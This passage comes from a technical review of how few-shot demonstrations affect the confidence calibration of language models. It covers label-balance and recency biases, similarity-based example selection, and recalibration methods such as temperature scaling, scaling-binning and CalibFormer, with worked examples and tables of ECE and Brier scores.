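The learner's probabilities are off by 17 points on average, but its ECE is only 0.06. Two groups of answers have a confidence of 75%. The "Positive" ones are right 50% of the time and the "Negative" ones 90% of the time, so together they are right 70% of the time and look well calibrated. The random answers to the reviews in the fourth row hide another error in the same way.

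Splitting the answers by label shows that the learner is overconfident when it answers "Positive" (mean confidence 82%, accuracy 65%) and underconfident when it answers "Negative" (mean confidence 67%, accuracy 85%). An evaluation that reports a single ECE for the whole test set would miss both errors.

A short prompt is only weak evidence of how common each label is, so it should shift a learner's estimate only slightly. Suppose the learner initially estimates that half of reviews are positive, and gives that estimate the weight of 20 examples. If three of four demonstrations are positive, the estimate rises to 13/24, or 54%, but if 30 of 40 are positive, it rises to 67%. An unrepresentative balance of labels could therefore do more harm in a long prompt than in a short one.

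Equal numbers of each label can be a mismatch too. If 1% of real cases are positive and the evidence in one case favors "Positive" by 9 to 1, the right probability is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.01}{9 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.99} = 8.3\%.$$

A learner that assumes the labels are as balanced in the test questions as in the prompt gives this case a probability of 90%. Balanced demonstrations are often recommended to keep a model from favoring one label, but they could lead to extreme overconfidence when the task is to detect a rare disease or a rare kind of abuse.

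### Majority-label and recency effects

Real models respond to the balance of labels, but not quite like this learner. Zhao and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four demonstrations and tested it on film reviews, half of which were positive. It strongly favored whichever label was more common in the prompt, which they call majority-label bias. A prompt with a single demonstration is the extreme case, because it contains only one label. On a task with 14 topics, GPT-3's average accuracy fell from 36.0% without demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute drops of this kind to the model repeating the demonstration's label.

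The order of the labels also mattered. When two positive examples were followed by two negative ones, the model was strongly biased toward "Negative". This recency bias could outweigh the majority label. In one prompt, three quarters of the examples were positive but the last one was negative, and nearly 90% of the model's answers were "Negative". If the model simply gave older examples less weight, each example would have to count only 54% as much as the next for three positive examples to tie with one final negative example.

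Zhao and colleagues report how often the model gave each answer here, not how confident it was, but these frequencies still limit how accurate it could be. Half of the test reviews were negative, so if 90% of the answers are "Negative", at most 50 of every 90 such answers, or about 56%, can be right. If the model's mean confidence in those answers is above 56%, it is overconfident.

The same reasoning applies to open-ended answers. On a test of factual knowledge with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated an answer from the prompt, but the correct answer was one of the prompt's answers for only 24.7% of questions. So at most about 49% of the repeated answers could be right.

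One of their examples does show probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a high probability of being positive, and its accuracy would have reached 94% with a threshold of 68% for "Positive" instead of 50%. If 68% marks the point where the two labels are equally likely, the prompt and the model's existing bias had together multiplied the odds of "Positive" by 0.68/0.32, or about 2. The 75/25 example has the same kind of shift, with a factor of 3.

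Correct demonstrations can still cause miscalibration if they differ from the test questions. Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes with three options each, one of which says that the answer can't be determined. When that option was correct in all eight demonstrations, GPT-3 got 99.9% of such questions right but only 13.2% of the questions that did have an answer. With a mixture of both kinds of demonstration, it got 96.8% and 76.0%. The most probable of three options has at least a third of their combined probability. If GPT-3 chose that option each time, its average confidence on the answerable questions was at least 33%, so its ECE on them was at least 0.20 when all the demonstrations were unanswerable.

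### Label balance in medical images

The answers of larger commercial models from 2024 also shifted with the balance of labels in the prompt. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether skin lesions in photographs were malignant, and asked GPT-4o and Gemini whether chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the models gave more positive answers as the share of positive examples rose, and the relationship was nearly linear in most cases.

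The models also learned a separate balance for each group of patients. When malignant examples were more common for one range of skin tones than for another, the models' predictions for the two groups differed by up to 30 percentage points. The difference between men and women in the chest X-rays was closer to 10 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that it was smaller because the models were much worse at identifying sex in X-rays than skin tone in photographs.

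A prompt can therefore have the right proportion of labels overall but the wrong proportion in every group. Suppose 25% of lesions are malignant in both groups, but the prompt shows 40% in one and 10% in the other, for 25% overall. When a photograph gives no useful evidence, a learner that relies on the prompt's proportion for each group will overestimate the probability of malignancy by 15 points in the first group and underestimate it by 15 points in the second. These errors cancel in the overall average.

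Xu and colleagues recommend matching the balance of labels in the demonstrations to the real cases, both overall and within groups. But even with balanced demonstrations, GPT-4o predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for patients with dark skin, though it had treated the two skin-tone groups almost equally without demonstrations. The test set had only 52 images per group, so the difference amounts to about five images and its size is uncertain.

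The experiment used predicted labels, partly because many commercial interfaces don't return token probabilities. It shows that the prompt changed some answers, but it doesn't measure how confident the models were in them.

### Similar and random demonstrations

Instead of using one set of examples for all questions, a program can search a collection of labelled examples for the ones nearest to each question. Dhar and colleagues did this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and compared the results with randomly chosen examples. The averages cover eight tasks for the open models and four for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

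| Model | ECE, random | ECE, nearest | Brier score, random | Brier score, nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.183 | 0.646 | 0.476 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.406 | 0.341 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.083 | 0.308 | 0.246 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.102 | 0.246 | 0.208 |

Both measures improved for every model. Phi-4-mini improved the most, but even with the nearest examples its ECE was higher than Qwen's with random ones.

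For Phi-4-mini, accuracy is also available for each task, which makes it possible to estimate what happened to its confidence. If the model was overconfident throughout, the change in confidence is the change in accuracy plus the change in ECE. All changes are in percentage points:

| Task | Number of labels | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE | Implied change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
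| WildGuard | 15 | +28.8 | −21.6 | +7.2 |
| MASSIVE (intent) | 60 | +24.5 | −10.5 | +14.0 |
| MetaTool | 47 | +22.6 | −13.6 | +9.0 |
| Toxic comments | 2 | +5.8 | −4.0 | +1.8 |
| MedQA | 4 | +4.6 | −4.5 | +0.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | +0.9 | −3.5 | −2.6 |
| When2Call | 3 | +0.7 | −3.3 | −2.6 |
| Amazon counterfactuals | 2 | −1.4 | +1.8 | +0.4 |

The nearest examples made Phi-4-mini better calibrated mostly by making it right more often. On average, its accuracy rose by 10.8 points and its ECE fell by 7.4, so its confidence rose by about 3.4 points. The exceptions are CommonsenseQA and When2Call, where accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement probably came from lower confidence.

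The biggest gains were on the three tasks with many labels, which may be because random demonstrations often leave out the right label. If 60 intents are equally common, ten random demonstrations include the right one only about 15% of the time. Requests with similar wording often have the same intent, so the nearest examples are much more likely to include it, perhaps several times. The model's tendency to repeat common labels then helps, because labels that appear often among the nearest examples are more likely to be right for that question.

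The number of labels can't fully explain these results. On When2Call, which has only three labels, the nearest examples lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.142 to 0.072 and Gemini's from 0.177 to 0.110. When2Call also accounts for most of Gemini's average improvement, since Gemini's mean ECE on the other three tasks fell only from 0.103 to 0.099.

Calibration on Amazon counterfactuals got worse for three of the four models. The task is to decide whether a sentence from a product review describes something that didn't happen, as in "I wish I had bought the larger size". ECE rose from 0.142 to 0.189 for Gemma, from 0.153 to 0.171 for Phi-4-mini and from 0.078 to 0.093 for Gemini. Gemma's increase is far larger than variation between random seeds would explain. Qwen's ECE fell slightly, but the Brier score got worse for all four models.

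One possible reason is that the embeddings found reviews of similar products instead of sentences with the same grammar. "I bought the larger size" is close in topic to the example above but has the opposite label. Dhar and colleagues similarly say, when discussing adding embeddings to their correction method, that a high similarity score often reflects superficial likeness. An easy check would be to count how often the nearest examples share the test question's label.

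Similar examples can improve a model's predictions even when they raise its ECE. On WildGuard, Qwen's ECE rose from 0.163 to 0.184 with the nearest examples, but its Brier score improved from 0.505 to 0.437. The improvement must have come from refinement, so Qwen's predictions were more informative but its confidence needed more correction.

Choosing examples by similarity changes both their content and the balance of their labels, so these results can't separate the two effects. A useful control would pick random examples with the same label counts as the most similar ones. If the random examples did nearly as well, the content of the similar examples would matter little beyond their label balance.

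### Other languages and irrelevant examples

Similar demonstrations also helped in several languages. In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-2-7B on English questions about short passages, then tested it on TyDiQA, whose questions people wrote directly in each language. The prompts included no demonstrations, two random ones or the two nearest to the question. Demonstrations improved both accuracy and calibration, and ECE was more than 10% lower with the nearest demonstrations than with random ones. Swahili, which has little training text, benefited clearly.

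All the demonstrations were in the language of the test question, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of demonstrations in another language. If anything, the demonstrations reduced a mismatch that the English training had created. That mismatch can be large. Across five models trained the same way, average ECE on a similar set of questions was 0.073 in English and about 0.18 in the other languages. Calibration measured in English is therefore a poor guide to calibration in other languages, and using English demonstrations might not make it a better one.

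Newer measurements also show differences between languages, but some are hard to interpret. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) lists an ECE of 0.239 for English and 0.412 for Arabic, with accuracies of 54% and 4.5%. It lists a Brier score of 0.119 for Arabic, but if both metrics describe the same confidence scores, an ECE of 0.412 requires a Brier score of at least 0.412², or 0.170. The values for Bengali and Hindi conflict in the same way.

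Even a few examples unrelated to the question can lower a model's performance. *SMMILE* (2025) tested 15 models on 111 medical problems that combine images and text, with demonstrations chosen by medical experts. A single noisy or irrelevant example lowered performance by up to 9.5%, while demonstrations improved it by only 8% on average in open-ended tests, so one bad example could cancel the benefit of the others. Any overconfidence would also grow unless the model's confidence fell along with its performance.

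## Correcting confidence when the demonstrations change

Recalibration compares a model's answers with the correct ones and adjusts its confidence to match its accuracy. Demonstrations make this harder because each new prompt can change the error that needs correcting. In experiments on LLaMA-2-7B, a correction fitted without demonstrations sometimes made calibration worse when the prompt included them. Fitting a new correction for every prompt avoids this but takes many labelled questions. Fitting it on the demonstrations themselves takes fewer additional labels, since they are already labelled. In the newest experiments, this removed between two fifths and three quarters of the average calibration error, but only with demonstrations from the same dataset as the test questions.

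### Why a correction may not transfer

Temperature scaling corrects confidence with a single number, the temperature T:

1. Run the model on labelled questions and record its raw score z for each possible label.
2. Turn the scores into probabilities with the formula below, and choose the T that gives the correct labels the highest log likelihood.
3. Apply the same formula, with that T, to the scores for new questions.

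$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, without changing the answer.

Suppose a model has 92% confidence in every answer on a two-label task and is right 80% of the time. The scores of its two labels differ by ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.44. Dividing the scores by a temperature of T = 1.76 reduces the difference to 1.39, which lowers the confidence to 80%, matching the accuracy. With another prompt, the model is again right 80% of the time, but its confidence is 75%. The same temperature lowers that to 65%, so ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.15.

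Changing the number of demonstrations can have this effect, because it changes both confidence and accuracy. Changing their labels can create errors that no temperature removes. In the earlier example of a prompt with too many positive reviews, the learner was overconfident when it answered "Positive" and underconfident when it answered "Negative". One temperature can't lower the first confidence and raise the second. Flipped labels are worse. If a model follows them and matches the true labels only 20% of the time, temperature scaling leaves an ECE of at least 0.30, because the model's confidence in the more probable of two labels is always at least 50%.

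The content of the demonstrations can change a model's probabilities even when their labels stay the same. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-J different sets of news articles as demonstrations, with the same labels in the same order. On test articles spread evenly over four topics, the average probability of "business" was 0.34 when the demonstrations leaned toward business and 0.25 when they leaned toward world news.

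### Three ways to fit the correction

Zhang and colleagues tested how closely the prompts used to fit a correction must match the final prompt. Using training questions, they fitted temperature scaling and scaling-binning, a method described below, to LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model. They fitted each method in three ways: once without demonstrations, separately for each shot count, and separately for each fixed prompt.

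The table shows ECE averaged over 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 demonstrations. RTE, like CB, is a task about whether one text supports another.

| Correction | SST-2 | CB | RTE | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.099 | 0.209 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| Temperature, fitted at zero shots | 0.087 | 0.177 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Temperature, fitted per shot count | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Temperature, fitted per prompt | 0.077 | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
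| Scaling-binning, fitted at zero shots | 0.052 | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.012 |
| Scaling-binning, fitted per shot count | 0.010 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| Scaling-binning, fitted per prompt | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.014 |

These averages are recalculated from the six ECE values in each row of the published tables because several of the printed averages are wrong. The largest error is for SST-2 with a separate temperature for each shot count. The printed average is 0.139, which would make the correction look harmful, but the six values average 0.082. On CB, the printed average for the zero-shot temperature is 0.209 but should be 0.177.

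AGNews is the clearest case of a correction that didn't transfer. The temperature fitted without demonstrations lowered zero-shot ECE from 0.089 to 0.067, but it raised ECE at all five other shot counts, for example from 0.121 to 0.160 with three demonstrations.

Fitting the temperature for the same number of demonstrations doesn't always help either. On CB with one demonstration, it raised ECE from 0.316 to 0.357. The choice of demonstration may be the reason, since LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy in this setting had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across repeated runs. A temperature that suits the average prompt can be wrong for most individual prompts. Fitting a temperature for each prompt gave the lowest average ECE, or tied for it, on all four tasks, but even this removed only about a quarter of the error on SST-2.

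### Scaling-binning

Scaling-binning, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, first fits a scaling function that maps the model's probabilities to corrected ones, again by minimizing log loss. It then adds a step, sorting the corrected confidences into ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Each new answer gets the average corrected confidence of the bin it falls into, so only ten values are possible.

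The bin average is the mean of the fitted function's values in the bin, not the share of right answers, so it varies less when there are few labelled questions. With 50 questions, each bin has five. If the model is right 80% of the time, the share of right answers in a bin of five has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

On SST-2 and AGNews, scaling-binning brought ECE to about 0.01. On RTE with eight demonstrations, scaling-binning fitted per prompt only lowered ECE from 0.120 to 0.117, while a temperature fitted per prompt lowered it to 0.097. Zhang and colleagues' claim that scaling-binning reduces calibration errors below 0.1 is therefore not true in every case.

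The binning step probably doesn't explain the large improvements by itself. Replacing the confidences in a bin with their average doesn't change the bin's mean confidence, so if the scaling function's confidences are 8 points too high on average, the binned ones are too. The scaling function may have fitted better than a single temperature could, or errors in opposite directions may have cancelled within bins. The published tables don't distinguish between these explanations.

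### Whether binning keeps the useful information

An ECE of 0.010 doesn't show that the corrected confidence is still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because giving every answer the same confidence can also produce a low ECE. Zhang and colleagues report only ECE after correction, so their results don't rule out that the corrected confidence is nearly constant.

In principle, using ten bins worsens the Brier score very little. Suppose the model's answers, ordered by confidence, rise evenly in accuracy from 55% to 100%. Accuracy then varies by only 4.5 points within each bin, and the Brier score worsens by the variance of accuracy within a bin, 0.045²/12, or about 0.0002. With a single bin, it would worsen by 0.45²/12, or about 0.017, a hundred times as much.

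The scaling function poses the greater risk. If the model's probabilities barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a good fit will map them all to nearly the same value, and ten bins of nearly equal confidence are no more useful than one. Temperature scaling has an advantage on two-label tasks because a single temperature moves all confidences toward or away from 50% without changing their order, which leaves AUROC unchanged. Reporting AUROC or the Brier score alongside ECE would show whether scaling-binning achieves its low ECE by making confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

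### Demonstrations as a validation set

All these corrections need labelled questions beyond the ones in the prompt, and they often need a new set of predictions for every prompt. Someone with many labelled examples might not need few-shot prompting. The demonstrations can be used instead, since the prompt already contains a record of how the model's prediction for each one compares with its label.

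Dhar and colleagues tested two ways of fitting a temperature to this record. The sequential version uses the predictions in order, so the first demonstration's prediction is zero-shot, the second's is one-shot, and so on. This mixes shot counts, each with its own calibration error. In the fixed-count version, the model predicts every demonstration from the same number of others, about half of the set, which requires extra calls to the model.

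Both methods have trouble with short prompts. If the model gets every demonstration right, the log likelihood keeps improving as the temperature falls, so the fitted temperature drops to the lowest value allowed. That value was 0.01 in these experiments, which makes confidence practically 100%. If a model is right 80% of the time and its predictions are independent, it will get all five demonstrations right in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of five-demonstration prompts, and temperature scaling would then make it practically certain of its next answer. A more cautious estimator, with a uniform prior over the model's accuracy, would put that accuracy at 6/7, or 86%, after five correct predictions.

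*D.Va* (2025) uses demonstrations for validation to choose examples for the prompt rather than to correct confidence. It sets aside the demonstration most similar to the test question and uses the model's prediction for that demonstration to judge which others to include.

### How CalibFormer works

Dhar and colleagues propose CalibFormer, a small Transformer with 0.61 million parameters that corrects a language model's confidence. It learns from many other tasks how to interpret five numbers at each position in the prompt: the language model's highest label probability, its second-highest, whether its previous prediction was right, the probability it gave the previous true label, and the square of 1 minus that probability.

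As an invented example, take the sentiment prompt from the beginning, with "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film." as demonstrations and "Amazing." as the test question. Suppose the model leans toward "Negative" for both demonstrations and toward "Positive" for the test question:

| Position | Highest probability | Second-highest | Previous answer right? | Previous true label's probability | Squared shortfall |
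|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpar acting. | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Beautiful film. | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Amazing. | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The last three entries in the top row are placeholders, because there is no previous prediction. CalibFormer uses the whole table to estimate the probability that the model's answer to "Amazing." is right. It then finds the temperature that gives the chosen label this probability and rescales the other labels' probabilities to match, without changing the answer.

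None of the five numbers includes question text or label names, so the same corrector can run on any classification task and any model that outputs its label probabilities. Adding representations of the questions' meaning made the corrector worse on new tasks. ECE averaged over the three open models rose from 0.054 to 0.085, apparently because the corrector had memorized features of its training tasks.

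Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on predictions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b for ten datasets with 2 to 70 labels. Each model-dataset pair supplied 5,000 sequences of 20 demonstrations and a test question, half with random demonstrations and half with similar ones. The training loss ignored the first five positions, so the corrector had to rely on the record instead of a general estimate of how often models are right. To cover more kinds of miscalibration, they also randomly softened some of the models' probabilities and replaced some true labels with ones drawn from the models' predictions.

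### Results on new models and tasks

The tests used four other models and the eight datasets described earlier. With random demonstrations, the averages were as follows, with the fixed-count version of temperature scaling for comparison:

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature | ECE, CalibFormer | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, temperature | Brier, CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 | 0.646 | 0.574 | 0.560 |
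| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.406 | 0.371 | 0.356 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.075 | 0.049 | 0.308 | 0.322 | 0.298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.223 |

CalibFormer had the lowest average error for every model. For Phi-4-mini and Gemma, the two worst-calibrated models, temperature scaling achieved almost nine tenths of CalibFormer's reduction in error without any training on other tasks.

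The difference matters more for Qwen and Gemini. Temperature scaling lowered their ECE but made their Brier scores worse, so their confidence must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This can happen because each prompt gets its own temperature, and noise in these temperatures can change the order in which answers rank by confidence. A single temperature would not change this order on a two-label task. Two equally reliable answers may get confidences of 99% and 70% only because the model happened to do well on one prompt's demonstrations. CalibFormer improved both ECE and Brier score on average for all four models.

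CalibFormer's architecture contributes little. Logistic regression on averages of the same kind of features reached an ECE of 0.057 over the three open models, compared with 0.054 for CalibFormer and 0.181 without correction. Keeping only the model's confidence and the record of right and wrong predictions gave 0.055. Isotonic calibration, which fits a flexible rising curve instead of one number, did much worse at 0.111, which Dhar and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. The main advantage seems to come from training on other tasks, which determines how much weight the corrector gives to a few correct predictions.

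Correction can also make calibration worse when a model is already well calibrated. With similar demonstrations, it raised Qwen's ECE on Amazon counterfactuals from 0.043 to 0.063. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge this risk but recommend CalibFormer as a default, because a user can't know beforehand whether a model is well calibrated on a task. They also point out that the method has no theoretical guarantee and doesn't extend easily to free-form answers.

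An open model can return all its predictions for the demonstrations in one pass if the labels start with different tokens. Gemini's interface doesn't return these predictions, so correcting a prompt with eight demonstrations takes eight additional calls. If an interface gives no probabilities at all, one can estimate them by sampling. Using estimates from 20 sampled labels hurt CalibFormer less than temperature scaling, at least for Phi-4-mini.

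### When the demonstrations are wrong or unrepresentative

A corrector that learns from wrongly labeled demonstrations can count correct predictions as errors. If a model is right 90% of the time on a two-label task but 20% of the demonstration labels are wrong at random, its predictions will match only 74% of those labels. A corrector that fits those labels accurately would set the model's confidence to 74% on average, 16 points below its accuracy on correctly labeled test data.

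Short prompts are especially sensitive to label changes. If a model has 95% confidence in all eight predictions and all eight match the labels, temperature scaling pushes its confidence to 100%. Changing one label lowers it to 87.5%.

Consistently flipped labels produce a different error, because the corrector measures the model's accuracy against the prompt's labels rather than the true ones. If the model keeps to the usual labels, almost all its predictions are counted as wrong, and the corrector will lower its confidence in correct answers. If the model adopts the flipped rule, its later predictions match the prompt's labels, and the corrector will support high confidence in false answers.

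Dhar and colleagues report no test with wrong demonstration labels. They replaced some labels during training to imitate well and badly calibrated models, but used the original labels in the evaluation. The experiment proposed earlier for prompts with random labels could fill this gap if it also scored the corrected confidence.

Giving less weight to suspicious labels could help. *TraceICL* (2026), which works with prompts that combine images and text, notes that real collections of examples contain annotation errors. It uses a smaller model to estimate the probability of each demonstration's answer and discounts improbable ones. This has a drawback for correcting confidence, because a correct answer to a hard question can also look improbable. Discounting such questions would underrepresent the cases the main model is most likely to get wrong, making it look more accurate than it is.

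Correct labels can also mislead a corrector if their balance is unrepresentative. The learner that saw 75% positive reviews was miscalibrated on a balanced test set, but its probabilities were exactly right for reviews with the prompt's 75/25 balance. Its predictions for the demonstrations would therefore show no error to correct. Li and colleagues similarly found that ordinary temperature scaling could fail when they fitted it on data with unbalanced labels. CalibFormer's tests took demonstrations and test questions from the same datasets, so they don't show how it handles a mismatch in label balance.

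### Averaging over several sets of demonstrations

Another approach, which needs no record of right and wrong predictions, is to ask the model the same question several times with different demonstrations and combine the label probabilities. If the model's confidence came from a peculiarity of one set of demonstrations, including the other sets should reduce its effect.

As with expected-value decoding, averaging the probabilities from separate runs never gives a worse Brier score than the runs' average score. It also never raises mean confidence above the runs' average, and it lowers confidence when the runs favour different labels. The lower confidence helps an overconfident model but hurts an underconfident one.

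Li and colleagues tested the idea on Flan-T5-large, a model from 2022 with 783 million parameters, using three demonstrations per prompt. They report that combining runs lowered ECE by 43% on average. That figure covers several learning methods, including fine-tuning, and takes the best result from varying the demonstrations, the wording of the prompt or both. The effect of demonstrations alone was much smaller:

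| Task | One set | Mean of several sets | Maximum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in party manifestos | 0.476 | 0.465 | 0.415 |
| Hate speech | 0.271 | 0.267 | 0.233 |

Plain averaging lowered the reported ECE by only 1% to 2%, while the maximum rule lowered it by 13% to 14%. The maximum rule takes each label's highest probability in any run and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if two runs give "Positive" 90% and 60%, averaging gives 75%. The maximum rule takes 90% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative", then rescales "Positive" to 69%. It usually flattens the probabilities more than averaging does, whether or not the model is overconfident, so part of its success may come from lowering confidence in general, which happened to suit this model.

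The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the ECE value for SST-2 in the same paper is impossible. The values for manifestos and hate speech are possible, but one explanation for the SST-2 value is that the column actually holds mean confidence. In that case, the lower values would show only that combining runs made the model less confident.

In newer work, Dhar and colleagues found a modest benefit from a similar method, which averaged Phi-4-mini's predictions over five random orders of the same demonstrations. ECE fell from 0.257 to 0.214 and the Brier score from 0.646 to 0.612, while accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Fitting a temperature to the demonstrations lowered ECE far more, to 0.091.

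They also tried a prompt-bias correction by Jang and colleagues, which predicts each demonstration from all the others and divides the test probabilities by the average of these predictions. It raised Phi-4-mini's ECE to 0.278 and lowered its accuracy from 59.0% to 56.2%. They used a simplified version that omitted the original's additional predictions for demonstrations with shuffled words, and Jang and colleagues designed the method to improve classification scores, not confidence. Like contextual calibration, it doesn't compare the model's predictions with the correct labels, so it can't detect overconfidence.
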